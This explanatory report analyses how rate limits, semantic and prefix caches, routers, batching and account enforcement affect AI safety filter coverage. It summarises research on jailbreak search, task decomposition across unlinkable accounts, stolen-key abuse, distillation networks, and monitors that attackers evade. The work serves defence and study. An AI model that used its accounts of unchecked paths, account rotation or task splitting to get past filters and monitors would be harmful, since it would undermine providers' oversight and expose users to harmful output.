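# Rate limits, caches and routing as weak points of AI safety filters

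## How a request reaches a deployed model and its safety filter

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Most people who use one reach it over a network, on machines run by a provider or a cloud company, with other software between them and the model. Some of that software is there to prevent misuse. A safety filter, usually a separate classifier much smaller than the main model, checks requests or answers and can block them. Most of the rest is there to save money or time, or to keep the service running under load. A gateway limits how much each customer may send, caches reuse earlier work, and routers choose which model will answer. These parts also determine whether a request reaches the filter and how often someone can try again after being blocked, so a mistake in one of them can make a good filter ineffective without anyone having to fool it.

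### One request, step by step

Suppose a traveller asks an airline's chat assistant whether she can change her ticket after check-in. The airline's application adds instructions to her question and sends the whole text, called the prompt, to a cloud service that runs the model. The next steps vary by provider. This section uses Microsoft's Azure products as the example because Microsoft documents most of the stages.

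The prompt arrives at the gateway, the entry service that identifies the caller (here the airline), applies limits and forwards the request. A rate limit caps the number of requests or, more usually, tokens per unit of time. Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model reads and writes. Microsoft's sample configuration allows 500 tokens a minute for each subscription key, but an operator can also count by network address or any other key it defines. The stated purpose is to stop one application from using up a shared quota and shutting out the rest. The gateway can count a prompt's tokens before forwarding it, so that a prompt over the limit never reaches the model. These limits apply regardless of whether the content is harmful.

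Next comes a cache lookup. Many travellers ask about changing tickets, in slightly different words, and a semantic cache stores past answers and returns one when a new question is similar enough to an old one. The gateway turns the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning, and compares it with the vectors of earlier prompts. If one lies close enough, the traveller gets the stored answer at once and the model never runs. (A prefix cache, deeper in the system, keeps the model's intermediate computation for the opening part of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins the same way.)

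If the cache has nothing suitable, a router may choose which of several models answers, often to send easy questions to a cheap one. A load balancer then spreads the work over several copies of a model. Microsoft's version can select copies in turn, by weight or by priority. Priority lets a customer use the capacity it has already paid for before buying more. A circuit breaker stops forwarding requests to a copy that no longer responds.

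Microsoft's input filter runs each prompt through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, which grade its severity as safe, low, medium or high. Optional classifiers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The customer chooses, within limits, the severity at which blocking starts, and a customer with special approval can turn blocking off and keep only the labels. Content can therefore be flagged, meaning the filter has recorded that it looks harmful, without being blocked. If the filter does block a prompt, the airline's application receives an error instead of an answer.

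The traveller's question passes, and the model starts processing it alongside other customers' requests. Most hosted services are multi-tenant, meaning they serve many separate customers from the same machines and caches. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard technique, continuous batching. At each step, the serving engine computes the next token for all active requests in one pass, and it admits a new request as soon as a finished one frees capacity. This keeps expensive processors busy, but the traveller's request is only one row in a shared batch, and its row can change while the model is still writing.

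An output filter runs the same kind of check on the answer. In streaming mode, the service sends the answer in pieces as the model generates it and stops if a classifier finds something above the threshold, but by then it has already sent the earlier pieces. Finally, the gateway can log prompts, answers and token counts for billing and auditing. Account enforcement, meaning warnings or bans based on an account's history, needs these kinds of records.

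An assistant that can act for the user, for example by rebooking a ticket, has more points where content can be checked. Microsoft lists four for such agents: the user's input, the agent's proposed call to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. The two tool checks are still in preview. The order of the stages can also vary. Microsoft's gateway can run its own content check on prompts, in addition to the filter at the model service, and an operator who builds the path from separate parts has to decide whether to put the filter before or after the cache.

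### Refusals inside the model, filters outside it

An AI assistant can have two defences against a request for help breaking into a computer system. The first is the model's tendency to decline such requests, which developers instil through training. It is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it is present whenever the model runs. The second is the filter, a separate program that works only if other software calls it, waits for its verdict and acts on it.

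*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a deployed system as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt. The inner filter passes the prompt or replaces it with a refusal, the model answers whatever got through, and the outer filter checks the answer. A jailbreak succeeds only if it passes both filters and the answer is harmful. Earlier studies had mostly tested the model alone. The team found that at least one safety filter could detect nearly every technique they tried, so the earlier success rates probably overstated the danger to a complete service. But "at least one" is a generous standard, since a real service does not run every available filter. The notation also assumes that both filters run on every request, which caches, routers and overload can prevent.

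The two defences also differ in how people repair them. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the remedy, a new classifier that was ready within three weeks. The company says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also increased false alarms on routine coding and debugging, and requests it blocks go to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Adding an operator's own restriction to a model's weights, by contrast, requires further training.

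Most filters read only text, and an output filter can judge an answer only once the model has written it. Zhang and colleagues built a filter that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes each next token, and compared it with a conventional output filter on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. The service released harmful content on 3.3% of prompts with the conventional filter, 1.7% with the activation filter, and 0.5% with both. These rates may not carry over to a commercial service, because the model was small (four billion parameters) and nobody adapted the prompts to the filters. The advantage of using both filters together is more likely to carry over.

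### Three attackers

Whether a deployment is safe depends on what the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's aim. Merging two of its categories leaves three types of attacker.

One attacker wants forbidden output, such as working malware. NIST calls this misuse enablement and treats it as a category specific to generative AI. Another wants to read or alter other people's traffic, for example to learn what a rival company has been asking or to change the answers its staff receive. NIST classes reading traffic as a privacy compromise and altering it as an integrity violation, but in a shared service both tend to go through the caches and batches that customers have in common. The third wants to stop the service, or just its filter, from working.

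Spying, tampering and sabotage are old problems. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, listed them as unauthorized release, modification and denial of use. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about shared machines, and they thought the biggest complication was that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. The same is true of hosted models, where a spy, tamperer or saboteur can have a valid key and a paid account.

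Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the service releases a prohibited answer, or if the decision on one user's request depends on data from another user's request. They exclude attacks that only reduce availability, so their results give little guidance about sabotage. In practice, these aims can overlap. If a service is fail-open, meaning it lets requests through unchecked when the filter gives no verdict, an attacker can get prohibited output by disabling the filter.

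### Complete mediation

Of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles, complete mediation bears most directly on filters: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They wrote that the check must cover start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They also advised designers to be sceptical of proposals to gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. This warning still applies fifty years later because a cached answer is close to a remembered check. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) applies the principle to AI agents and calls for a check on every access attempt, not only the first, and on every incoming prompt and outgoing response.

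Another of the eight principles explains why gaps can last. When a mechanism grants access only on explicit permission, a mistake tends to refuse people, who then complain, but when it blocks only what is forbidden, a mistake tends to let things through, and normal use may never reveal it. A safety filter is of the second kind, so if it silently stops running on some share of traffic, nearly all users will see no difference.

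The analogy with 1975 fails in one respect, because whether a user may open a file has a definite answer, while a filter's verdict is a statistical guess. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish two properties, and a service can do well on one but badly on the other. "Mediation correctness" is whether the system applies the operator's policy to every request as declared. "Policy effectiveness" is whether the policy recognises harmful content when it is applied.

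### Coverage and miss rate in one formula

A little arithmetic puts the two together. Let c be the share of harmful requests that reach the filter before they take effect. Let m be the filter's miss rate, the share of the harmful requests reaching it that it wrongly allows. If the service has both an input and an output filter, m is the share that gets past both. A harmful request can stay unblocked because it never reached the filter, which happens to a share 1 − c, or because it did and the filter missed it, which happens to a share c·m. No request falls into both groups, so the shares add up:

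unblocked share = (1 − c) + c·m

Suppose the filter checks c = 99.5% of harmful requests and misses m = 1% of those it checks. The unchecked requests contribute 0.5% and the missed ones 0.995 × 1% = 0.995%, for a total of 1.495%. Out of 100,000 harmful requests, 1,495 reach the model unblocked, 500 because they were never checked and 995 because the filter missed them. An operator who knew only that the filter catches 99% would have expected 1,000.

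The coverage figure here is invented. The miss rate is of the same order as the one Anthropic reports for its new classifier against one known technique, and a filter's miss rate across everything attackers try could be a good deal higher. The formula has the same shape whatever the numbers. If the filter were ten times better, with m = 0.1%, the total would fall to about 0.6%. Even a perfect filter would leave 0.5%, because no improvement to the classifier can bring the total below 1 − c. At these values, losing a percentage point of coverage raises the total by almost exactly as much as adding a percentage point to the miss rate. Tests that send every prompt straight to the filter, as Xin and colleagues' did, measure m and hold c at 100% by construction.

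Even if a request gets past the filter, the model may still refuse it because of its own training. How reliably models do this varies.

One experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes close to changing c while leaving m alone. They kept their detectors and rules the same, but stored the results by row in the shared batch instead of by request, and stopped clearing a row's data when a new request took it over. This changed 904 of 1,704 decisions, and the service released its answers to 878 HarmBench requests that the intact system had refused. Ordinary batching caused these errors without an attacker. Some of the released answers were surely harmless, since the model without any filter gave harmful answers to only 39.4% of HarmBench prompts. The researchers broke the bookkeeping on purpose, and saw no mix-ups in 37,488 runs when it was intact. Still, the detectors were equally good in both conditions,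 so testing them alone would not have revealed the fault.

### Why the average misleads

Operators who measure coverage normally do so over all traffic, nearly all of which is harmless. That figure equals c only if harmful requests skip the filter as often as harmless ones do. This is true if the gaps fall at random, but many do not. For instance, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, its filter does not check prompts and completions that audio models such as Whisper process. This exemption may matter little, because Whisper only turns speech into text, but it shows how gaps usually arise. Coverage is complete on one path and zero on another, and 99.5% is the average over the two.

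When an attacker can choose the path, the relevant figure is the lowest coverage on any path they can reach, not the average. For requests sent down the unchecked path, c is zero, so the formula gives 100% however good the filter is.

People who find the unchecked path and always use it may barely change the operator's statistics. Suppose they send 1% of harmful requests, while the other 99% behave as in the worked example. The overall share of harmful requests that go unblocked rises from 1.495% to about 2.5%. The operator could mistake this for a slight decline in the classifier's performance, but retraining the classifier would not fix it.

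Truly random gaps, such as a filter that times out on one request in two hundred regardless of who sends it, are harder for an attacker to exploit. The attacker cannot choose which request goes unchecked and has to keep sending, so the chance of success depends on how many attempts the service allows.

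## Rate limits and account enforcement as a cap on attempts

Rate limits and account enforcement determine how many attempts a service allows. Rate limits apply regardless of what a request contains, and a customer who hits one can usually continue seconds later. Account enforcement depends on an account's history, including its flags, and a banned customer has to find another way to access the service.

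Providers present rate limits partly as a safety measure. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, which sets out how much customers may send to its Claude models, lists both mitigating misuse and managing capacity as purposes. Rate limits plausibly reduce misuse by capping an attacker's attempts, but commercial limits are generous and apply to accounts, which an attacker can replace. Most of the protection therefore has to come from how the provider responds when its filters flag misuse.

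### What the limits count

A request limit caps the number of requests per minute, however long they are. A token limit caps the amount of text, usually with separate allowances for what the customer sends and what the model writes. A concurrency limit caps how many requests can be in progress at once. If that limit is ten and each answer takes five seconds, a customer can finish at most 120 requests a minute. A spending limit caps the bill for a period such as a month.

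Anthropic publishes request, token and spending limits, and sets them for each organisation as a whole. These are the standard ones for Claude Opus 5.5:

| Tier | Requests per minute | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute | Monthly spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,000 | 2,000,000 | 400,000 | $500 |
| Build | 10,000 | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Scale | 13,000 | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 | $200,000 |

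For some older models, the limit starts at 1,000 requests a minute. New organisations may begin below all of these figures, in an evaluation tier that Anthropic describes as part of its fraud prevention. A separate ramp limit lets an organisation exceed its recent peak usage by only a fixed step each minute. An operator's own gateway can be much stricter, as in Microsoft's sample configuration.

Of these limits, only the request limit counts every attempt equally. A Start customer who sends 500 tokens per request to Opus 5.5 reaches the request and input limits together, and with longer prompts the input limit comes first. However, Anthropic does not count input tokens read from the prefix cache. In its example, a customer who gets 80% of input from the cache can send 10 million tokens a minute under a 2 million limit. Repeated attempts at the same goal tend to share much of their text, and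 a request blocked by an input filter produces no answer to count against the output limit. Token limits may therefore be loosest on repeated attempts, which a defender most wants to slow down.

### The token bucket

Anthropic enforces its limits with the token bucket, a standard networking algorithm. The "tokens" are permits, not pieces of text. The bucket holds at most C permits and refills at a steady rate of r per second. Each request uses one permit, and a request made when the bucket is empty gets an error.

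Take a limit of 60 requests a minute, with C = 60 and r = 1. A customer who has been idle for a minute has a full bucket. If she sends 100 requests at once, 60 go through and 40 fail. Ten seconds later she has ten permits again. Starting from a full bucket, the most she can send in T seconds is

C + rT

which comes to 60 + 3,600 = 3,660 requests in an hour.

A simpler design counts requests and resets the count at the start of each minute. A customer can then send 60 requests just before the reset and 60 just after it, for a total of 120 within two seconds. The bucket would have allowed about 62. A smaller bucket smooths traffic further. With C = 1, a limit of 60 requests per minute becomes one request per second, and Anthropic warns that it may enforce limits over such short intervals.

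The size of the bucket hardly matters to someone who plans hundreds of thousands of attempts, because the refill over time, rT, soon becomes much larger than the capacity, C. The bucket also stores only its current level, so an account that sent 10,000 blocked requests yesterday has the same full bucket this morning as one that sent none.

### The chance of at least one success

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and suppose for now that attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore

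chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the service stops 999 out of 1,000 harmful attempts, so that p = 0.001. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so the attacker has a 9.5% chance of at least one success. That chance rises to 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. To keep it below 1%, the operator would have to stop the attacker after ten attempts.

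When the chance p that a single attempt succeeds is small, the attacker's overall chance of success depends almost entirely on n·p, where n is the number of attempts. An operator therefore gets nearly the same protection from cutting p to a tenth as from allowing a tenth of the attempts. A thousand attempts at p = 0.0001 give the attacker about a 9.5% chance of success, as do a hundred attempts at p = 0.001. The strongest argument for rate limits is that, in theory, a cap on attempts protects as well as a better filter and is probably cheaper.

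Real attempts are not independent, so assuming that they are can overstate or understate the chance that one succeeds. A filter that always gives the same verdict on the same text will block a thousand identical copies if it blocks one, so only variations count as new attempts. But a sender who sees refusals can learn which variations fail and raise p on later attempts.

### When some requests are easier than others

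The formula also assumes one value of p for everything, but a service may refuse one harmful request nearly every time and another only usually. A convenient way to describe this is to draw p for each request from a Beta(a, b) distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 whose density is proportional to

p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1)

The average of the beta distribution is a/(a + b). When a is below 1, the density piles up near zero, so many requests are very hard to get answered.

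A request with success chance p is still unbroken after n tries with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the share of all requests still unbroken, multiply this by the density and integrate over p. The multiplication only adds n to the exponent of (1 − p), so the integral has the same form as before, with b + n in place of b:

unbroken share = B(a, b + n) / B(a, b) = Γ(a + b)·Γ(b + n) / (Γ(b)·Γ(a + b + n))

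Here B is the beta function, the constant that makes the density integrate to one, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large n, the ratio Γ(b + n)/Γ(a + b + n) is close to n^(−a), and so

unbroken share ≈ [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] · n^(−a)

After n tries, the requests that remain are mostly those with p below about 1/n. The density of p near zero behaves like p^(a−1), so the share of requests in that range is roughly proportional to (1/n)^a, which explains the exponent.

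With a = 0.4 and b = 4, the average chance p that a try succeeds is 9%. Ten tries per request break 41% of requests, 100 tries break 74%, and 1,000 break 89%. If every request had the same 9% chance, fewer than one in ten thousand would survive 100 tries. Here 26% do, because some requests have a p so low that they resist for a long time.

It also makes a limit less effective than the simple formula suggests. In this example, cutting the allowance from 1,000 tries to 100 raises the share of requests that never get through only from 11% to 26%. The easiest requests get through within the first few tries, which no commercial limit would prevent.

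### Predicting a thousand tries from a hundred

The law has a practical use, since testing a service a thousand times per request is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried each of 159 harmful requests 100 times and predicted what share would have succeeded by the thousandth try. They estimate a from the number of successes per request and then scale the share that is still unbroken:

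unbroken after N tries = unbroken after n tries × (n/N)^a

If 40% of requests hold after 100 tries and a = 0.4, for instance, the prediction is that 16% will hold after 1,000.

Across twelve combinations of attack method, model and judge, the new method's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The usual shortcut, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true one, was off by 12.04. The shortcut goes wrong because it gives a request with no success in 100 tries a rate of zero, and so predicts that it will never succeed. In one combination, attacks had succeeded on 75.2% of requests by the thousandth try. The new method predicted 74.3% and the shortcut 63.4%. The new method's worst prediction missed by about six points.

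Feng and colleagues also found that one attack method did worse than another on a single try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a test with one try per request can rank threats in the wrong order. (They write in one sentence that risk grows faster when a is small, but their formulas imply the opposite for a given starting point.) The main limitation is that they attacked models with no separate safety filter. The fitted a is also specific to one set of requests and one attack, so an operator would have to repeat the measurement on the complete service.

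A related problem is that a model may give a harmful answer to a particular prompt only very rarely, say once in 10,000 times. Plain testing would need about 10,000 samples to see one case. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to estimate such a probability from 500 samples. The method steers the model's activations to produce an unsafe variant that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the difference between the variant and the original. This requires access to the model's internals, so providers can use it more easily than outside testers.

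Any such estimate depends on which prompts the tester chooses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often twelve models consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and the probabilities varied substantially with the distribution of prompts as well as with the model. Attackers choose prompts for their effect, so p measured on ordinary traffic will probably be too low for them, and a limit based on it will be too loose.

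### How many tries an attack needs

A rate limit protects the filter only if the attack needs many tries, the service can link those tries to one attacker, and the limit stops the attacker before a try succeeds.

Some attacks need many attempts. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that an automated attack took about 660,000 queries and $330 against one deployed filter, and 800,000 queries and $210 against another. The attack drew many flags, but the accounts it used were exempt from bans.

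Other attacks need very few attempts. Finding a weakness may take hundreds of thousands of tries, but if it also works for other people and other requests, using it takes only one. Attackers also don't need to search if they know of a path that the filter doesn't check, or if a harmful task has been split into parts that each look harmless, since the filter has no reason to block any of them. A cap on attempts makes finding a weakness slower and more expensive, but it does little to stop people from using one that is already known.

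### Whether the limit stops the attacker in time

Sending 660,000 queries takes 9.2 days at a strict limit of 50 requests a minute, and 2.75 hours at 4,000 a minute, Anthropic's standard Start limit for Opus 5.5. Neither limit would stop a determined attacker. To make the campaign last a year, the provider would have to cap requests at about 1.3 a minute, which few paying customers would accept. Spending limits do not help much either, because both reported costs fit within the Start tier's $500 monthly limit.

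Flags can stop the campaign much earlier. As an invented example, suppose one attempt in ten draws a flag and the provider suspends an account after 50 flags. The account then lasts for about 500 attempts, which take ten minutes at 50 requests a minute and 7.5 seconds at 4,000. In both cases, more than 99.9% of the campaign remains. The outcome depends on whether anyone acts on the flags, and the speed of the traffic makes little difference.

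Speed does matter if a person has to review the account before the provider suspends it. A reviewer who takes a day to get to it can still stop the campaign at 50 requests a minute, but will be far too late for the one at 4,000. So a rate limit can give reviewers more time to act, and a provider with high limits needs to suspend accounts automatically, at least until someone can look at them.

### Many accounts and stolen keys

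An attacker who loses an account after every 500 attempts would need 1,320 accounts to make 660,000 attempts. Larger networks of accounts exist. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Their purpose was distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which is not a lot for a business customer.

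According to Anthropic, the developers bought access through commercial proxy services, which resell it from large pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, which made it harder to detect. Limits per organisation do little to restrict such a network, because each added account raises its total allowance.

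Anthropic detected the campaigns mostly through information about the accounts, including shared payment methods, synchronised timing, network addresses and request metadata. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign, by far the largest at over 13 million exchanges, while it was still running. All of this is Anthropic's own account, and the company has a commercial interest in the matter. Just Security reports that OpenAI similarly complained to a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

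A thief can also use other people's accounts. A customer's software identifies itself with an API key, a secret code that it sends with each request, and developers sometimes publish these keys by accident. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that Microsoft noticed in late July 2024 that someone was using its customers' keys to generate illicit content. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people that December. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four of them and describes their network, which the company calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the members collected exposed credentials from public sources, altered the capabilities of the AI services they reached, and resold access with instructions for producing harmful material, including sexual images of celebrities. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Microsoft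 Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, adds that the complaint alleges technical circumvention as well as stolen keys.

Unlike requests from fraudulent accounts, requests made with a stolen key arrive under a real customer's name, with that customer's limits and good history. A ban would cut off the victim, so the provider has to notice that the account's behaviour has changed, then replace the key and leave the customer's access intact. Resale makes this harder because one key may serve many unrelated attackers.

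### Comparing requests with one another

The idea of judging requests together is older than chatbots. This is called stateful detection because each decision depends on stored information about earlier requests. Small changes to a picture can alter an image classifier's result, and an attacker can find such changes by sending many slightly different versions. In 2019, Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed keeping a compact record of each account's queries and flagging accounts whose queries were unusually similar. Blacklight, published in 2022, compared image fingerprints across all users, so switching accounts did not help attackers. By 2023, Ryan Feng, Ashish Hooda and colleagues had shown that attackers who adapted to several of these defences could defeat them.

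Related requests are harder to detect in language because they need not look alike. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) studied attackers who split a harmful task into innocuous questions and combined the answers themselves. A monitor that looked for clusters of harmful requests across separate conversations helped, but the divided tasks still often got past it.

Some of the same researchers then built a monitor for live traffic, described in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score. The system also turns the request into a vector and assigns it to the nearest cluster of earlier requests from all accounts. If a request looks suspicious enough by itself, or if a cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious ones, a language model compares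 the most suspicious examples to determine whether they belong to one campaign. Most requests never reach this last step, so the system adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

The test attacks were cybersecurity exercises that one AI agent had divided among several others. At modest rates of false alarms, the ordinary monitor caught only about 20% of them, though it caught nearly all attacks that stayed within one conversation. Results for the new monitor depended on how much harmless traffic surrounded the attack:

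| Harmless traffic per unit of attack traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |

The gain is moderate. Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught if the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests, so others may get through first. At a ratio of a hundred harmless conversations to each harmful one, a mix with 272 harmful conversations has 27,200 harmless ones, and 1.47% of those is about 400. A commercial service would have far more harmless traffic per attack, and the researchers say their advantage narrows as that ratio grows.

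Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that a campaign could be spread across neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous examples could linger in a cluster and cause false alarms. The team changed the design so that the monitor now compares each request with several related clusters and removes duplicates. The monitor also catches ordinary jailbreaks, because people who develop them try many similar variants, often from new accounts. Such a search leaves traces even when no single account makes many attempts.

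Detectors for distillation also look at traffic in bulk. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) uses a statistical test to check whether a window of requests could have come from the same distribution as past harmless traffic. This worked on fourteen pairings of attack and normal traffic, including windows that mixed several users. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) gives reasons for caution about such tests. In its own experiments, the colluding accounts made up 14–50% of a window, and the real share would be orders of magnitude smaller. The researchers built most of those accounts by drawing prompts from a pool, which made them less focused on particular topics than real users. In one setting, accounts built this way from random real prompts also stood out from ordinary traffic, so a detector could score well by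 recognising how the accounts were built. The paper calls for measurements on real logs, which only providers have.

### What no monitor can see

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, ask how well an ideal monitor could stop an attacker who divides a task among accounts that the service cannot link. They argue that innocent users also ask for the individual parts, so if nothing in the traffic reveals whose answers will be combined, the monitor cannot tell the attacker's request for a part from an innocent one. To stop the task, it has to block at least one part for everyone, including the innocent users who want it.

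When the attacker gets one try per part, the lowest achievable rate of success is

1 − B/D

where B is the expected number of innocent requests that the monitor blocks, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. In a simplified version of their dataset, there are 91 harmful tasks with 365 parts in total and one innocent request for each part. Blocking one part of every task stops all the attacks, but it also turns away 91 of the 365 innocent requests, or 25%. If the provider is willing to turn away only 1%, which is 3.65 requests, the attacker's success rate cannot fall below 1 − 3.65/91, or 96%. A better classifier does not change this, because the ideal monitor already knows exactly what each request would provide.

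Retries make an attacker more likely to succeed. Suppose a task has four parts and each try at a part gets through the filter half the time. With one try per part, the attacker completes the task 6% of the time. With five tries per part, that rises to 88%.

Sun and colleagues allowed a monitor to block at most 1% of innocent requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten policies they tested, including an adaptation of Brown and colleagues' design, either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. On types of task that were new to the defences, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and always by the second.

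These numbers come from a hard case for defenders. The tasks are synthetic programming exercises, selected so that every part would get an answer on its own, and the attacker can have any number of unlinkable accounts. It is unclear how many real harmful projects divide so neatly. Brown and colleagues' results are more hopeful, seemingly mainly because of a difference in how many innocent people want the same things. The parts of an attack stand out as a cluster if they are unusual, but not if thousands of ordinary programmers ask for them every day.

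The theory also shows that a provider can restrict new accounts with little effect on innocent users if those users return through stable, recognisable accounts while attacks arrive on new ones. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend linking identities reliably, placing a burden on each new one, or controlling how people use the answers. Anthropic's lower starting limits and its ramp limit impose such a burden. The company also says it has strengthened verification for the educational, security-research and start-up accounts that fraudsters exploited most. So rate limits may do more good as a restriction on new accounts than as a cap on established ones.

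### Retraining the filter on observed attempts

A provider can use attempts to improve the filter as well as to ban accounts. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a filter can learn from very few examples. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, had a language model write 1,000 variants per strategy, and retrained a filter on these and harmless prompts. Averaged over three models, the success rate of new attempts fell by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for modified versions of them. The filter refused slightly more harmless requests than before.

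In the formula above, retraining lowers p before the attacker has used all n attempts. It also works against reuse, which rate limits do little to prevent, because the provider is likely to see a jailbreak that thousands of people share. The filters and attacks in the study are now two years old, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. Anthropic's new classifier for Claude Fable 5 applied the same principle to a live service.

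Peng and colleagues assume that the provider can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, for instance with a slower review of the answers. This is a demanding assumption, because flags usually record attempts that the filter noticed, and a successful attempt may have left none. One way to find such an attempt is to look at what a heavily flagged account sent just before the flags stopped.

### Wrongful bans, shared addresses and deleted logs

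A provider that bans flagged accounts will sometimes ban innocent customers. When attackers are rare, an error rate that looks excellent in a test can be unacceptable. Suppose 100 of a service's million accounts belong to attackers, and a rule catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging one innocent account in a thousand. The provider would then ban 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent customers.

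Account suspension is a particular risk for large customers. If an airline's assistant sends a million requests a day through a filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it gets 1,000 false flags a day, and a rule that suspends accounts after 50 flags would shut it down in little more than an hour. The provider could use the share of requests flagged instead of the number, but attackers can lower that share by adding harmless traffic, as the proxy networks did. The provider also sees all the airline's travellers as one organisation, so a single abusive traveller can put the service at risk for everyone else. The airline can reduce this risk by setting its own limits for each traveller and giving the provider a pseudonymous identifier for each one.

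Network addresses are a poor substitute for account identifiers. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* had to use disguised addresses in place of accounts. It notes that shared addresses merge several users into one, while VPNs, which route traffic through other machines, split one user into several. A university behind one address may look like a single very active customer. Providers can allow for this by taking milder steps, such as lowering the limit or requesting verification, before they ban anyone.

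Cross-account detection also requires the provider to keep information about all users' requests, though most users are innocent. Sun and colleagues note that stronger identification reduces users' access and privacy. Brown and colleagues' monitor reduces the burden somewhat by storing cluster summaries and a selection of suspicious transcripts, so it does not have to search every past conversation. But it cannot use deleted records. A campaign of 660,000 queries at 50 a minute takes about nine days, so if a provider keeps records for a week, the earliest ones are deleted before the campaign ends. *The Limits of Query Monitoring* also excludes accounts with little activity from its analysis, although it notes that a patient attacker would hide among them.

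## Response caches that match questions by similarity

A harmful answer normally reaches only the person who asked for it. If a service caches and reuses the answer, one successful attempt can affect hundreds of other people, and a cap on attempts does little to protect them. Even without an attacker, a cached answer may reach its next reader without passing the safety filter again.

An exact-match cache reuses an answer only when someone sends the same text again. This is safe if the answer depends only on the text, but people rarely phrase a question exactly the same way. A semantic cache also reuses answers for similar questions, so it finds a match more often but also returns more wrong answers.

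### From a question to a stored answer

Wu, Wang and colleagues describe the workings of GPTCache, a widely used open-source semantic cache, in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, a paper from the NDSS 2026 security conference. The program that computes a question's vector is called an embedding model. Using these vectors, the cache picks out the five stored questions nearest to the new one. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity,

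cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| · |v|)

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and about 0 when they have nothing in common. A slower, more accurate model scores each of the five against the new question. If the best score reaches a threshold, 0.8 by default, the cache returns that question's stored answer. This is a hit. On a miss, the main model answers, and the cache stores the new question with its answer. The cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba are simpler and use one embedding model for both steps.

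Caches delete old entries to make room for new ones, a process called eviction. GPTCache holds 1,000 entries by default and, when full, discards either the oldest or the least recently used. Alibaba's cache deletes each entry after ten seconds unless the operator chooses another period.

### Two questions about warfarin

Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy's AI assistant, "Which painkillers are not safe to take with warfarin?" Warfarin is a blood thinner, and taking ibuprofen, aspirin or naproxen with it raises the risk of bleeding. The model replies with only those three names, and the cache stores the reply. An hour later, another customer asks, "Which painkillers are safe to take with warfarin?" The questions differ by one word, so an embedding model might well give them a similarity of 0.95. If the cache reuses replies above a threshold of 0.8, the second customer receives the list of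 drugs to avoid as a list of safe ones. This can happen without an attack, and a safety filter is unlikely to block the names of three common painkillers.

A threshold of 0.96 would separate this pair, but it would also reject many honest rewordings. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Similarity Is Not Validity* that if a wrong match scores at least as high as a right one, every threshold that admits the right match also admits the wrong one.

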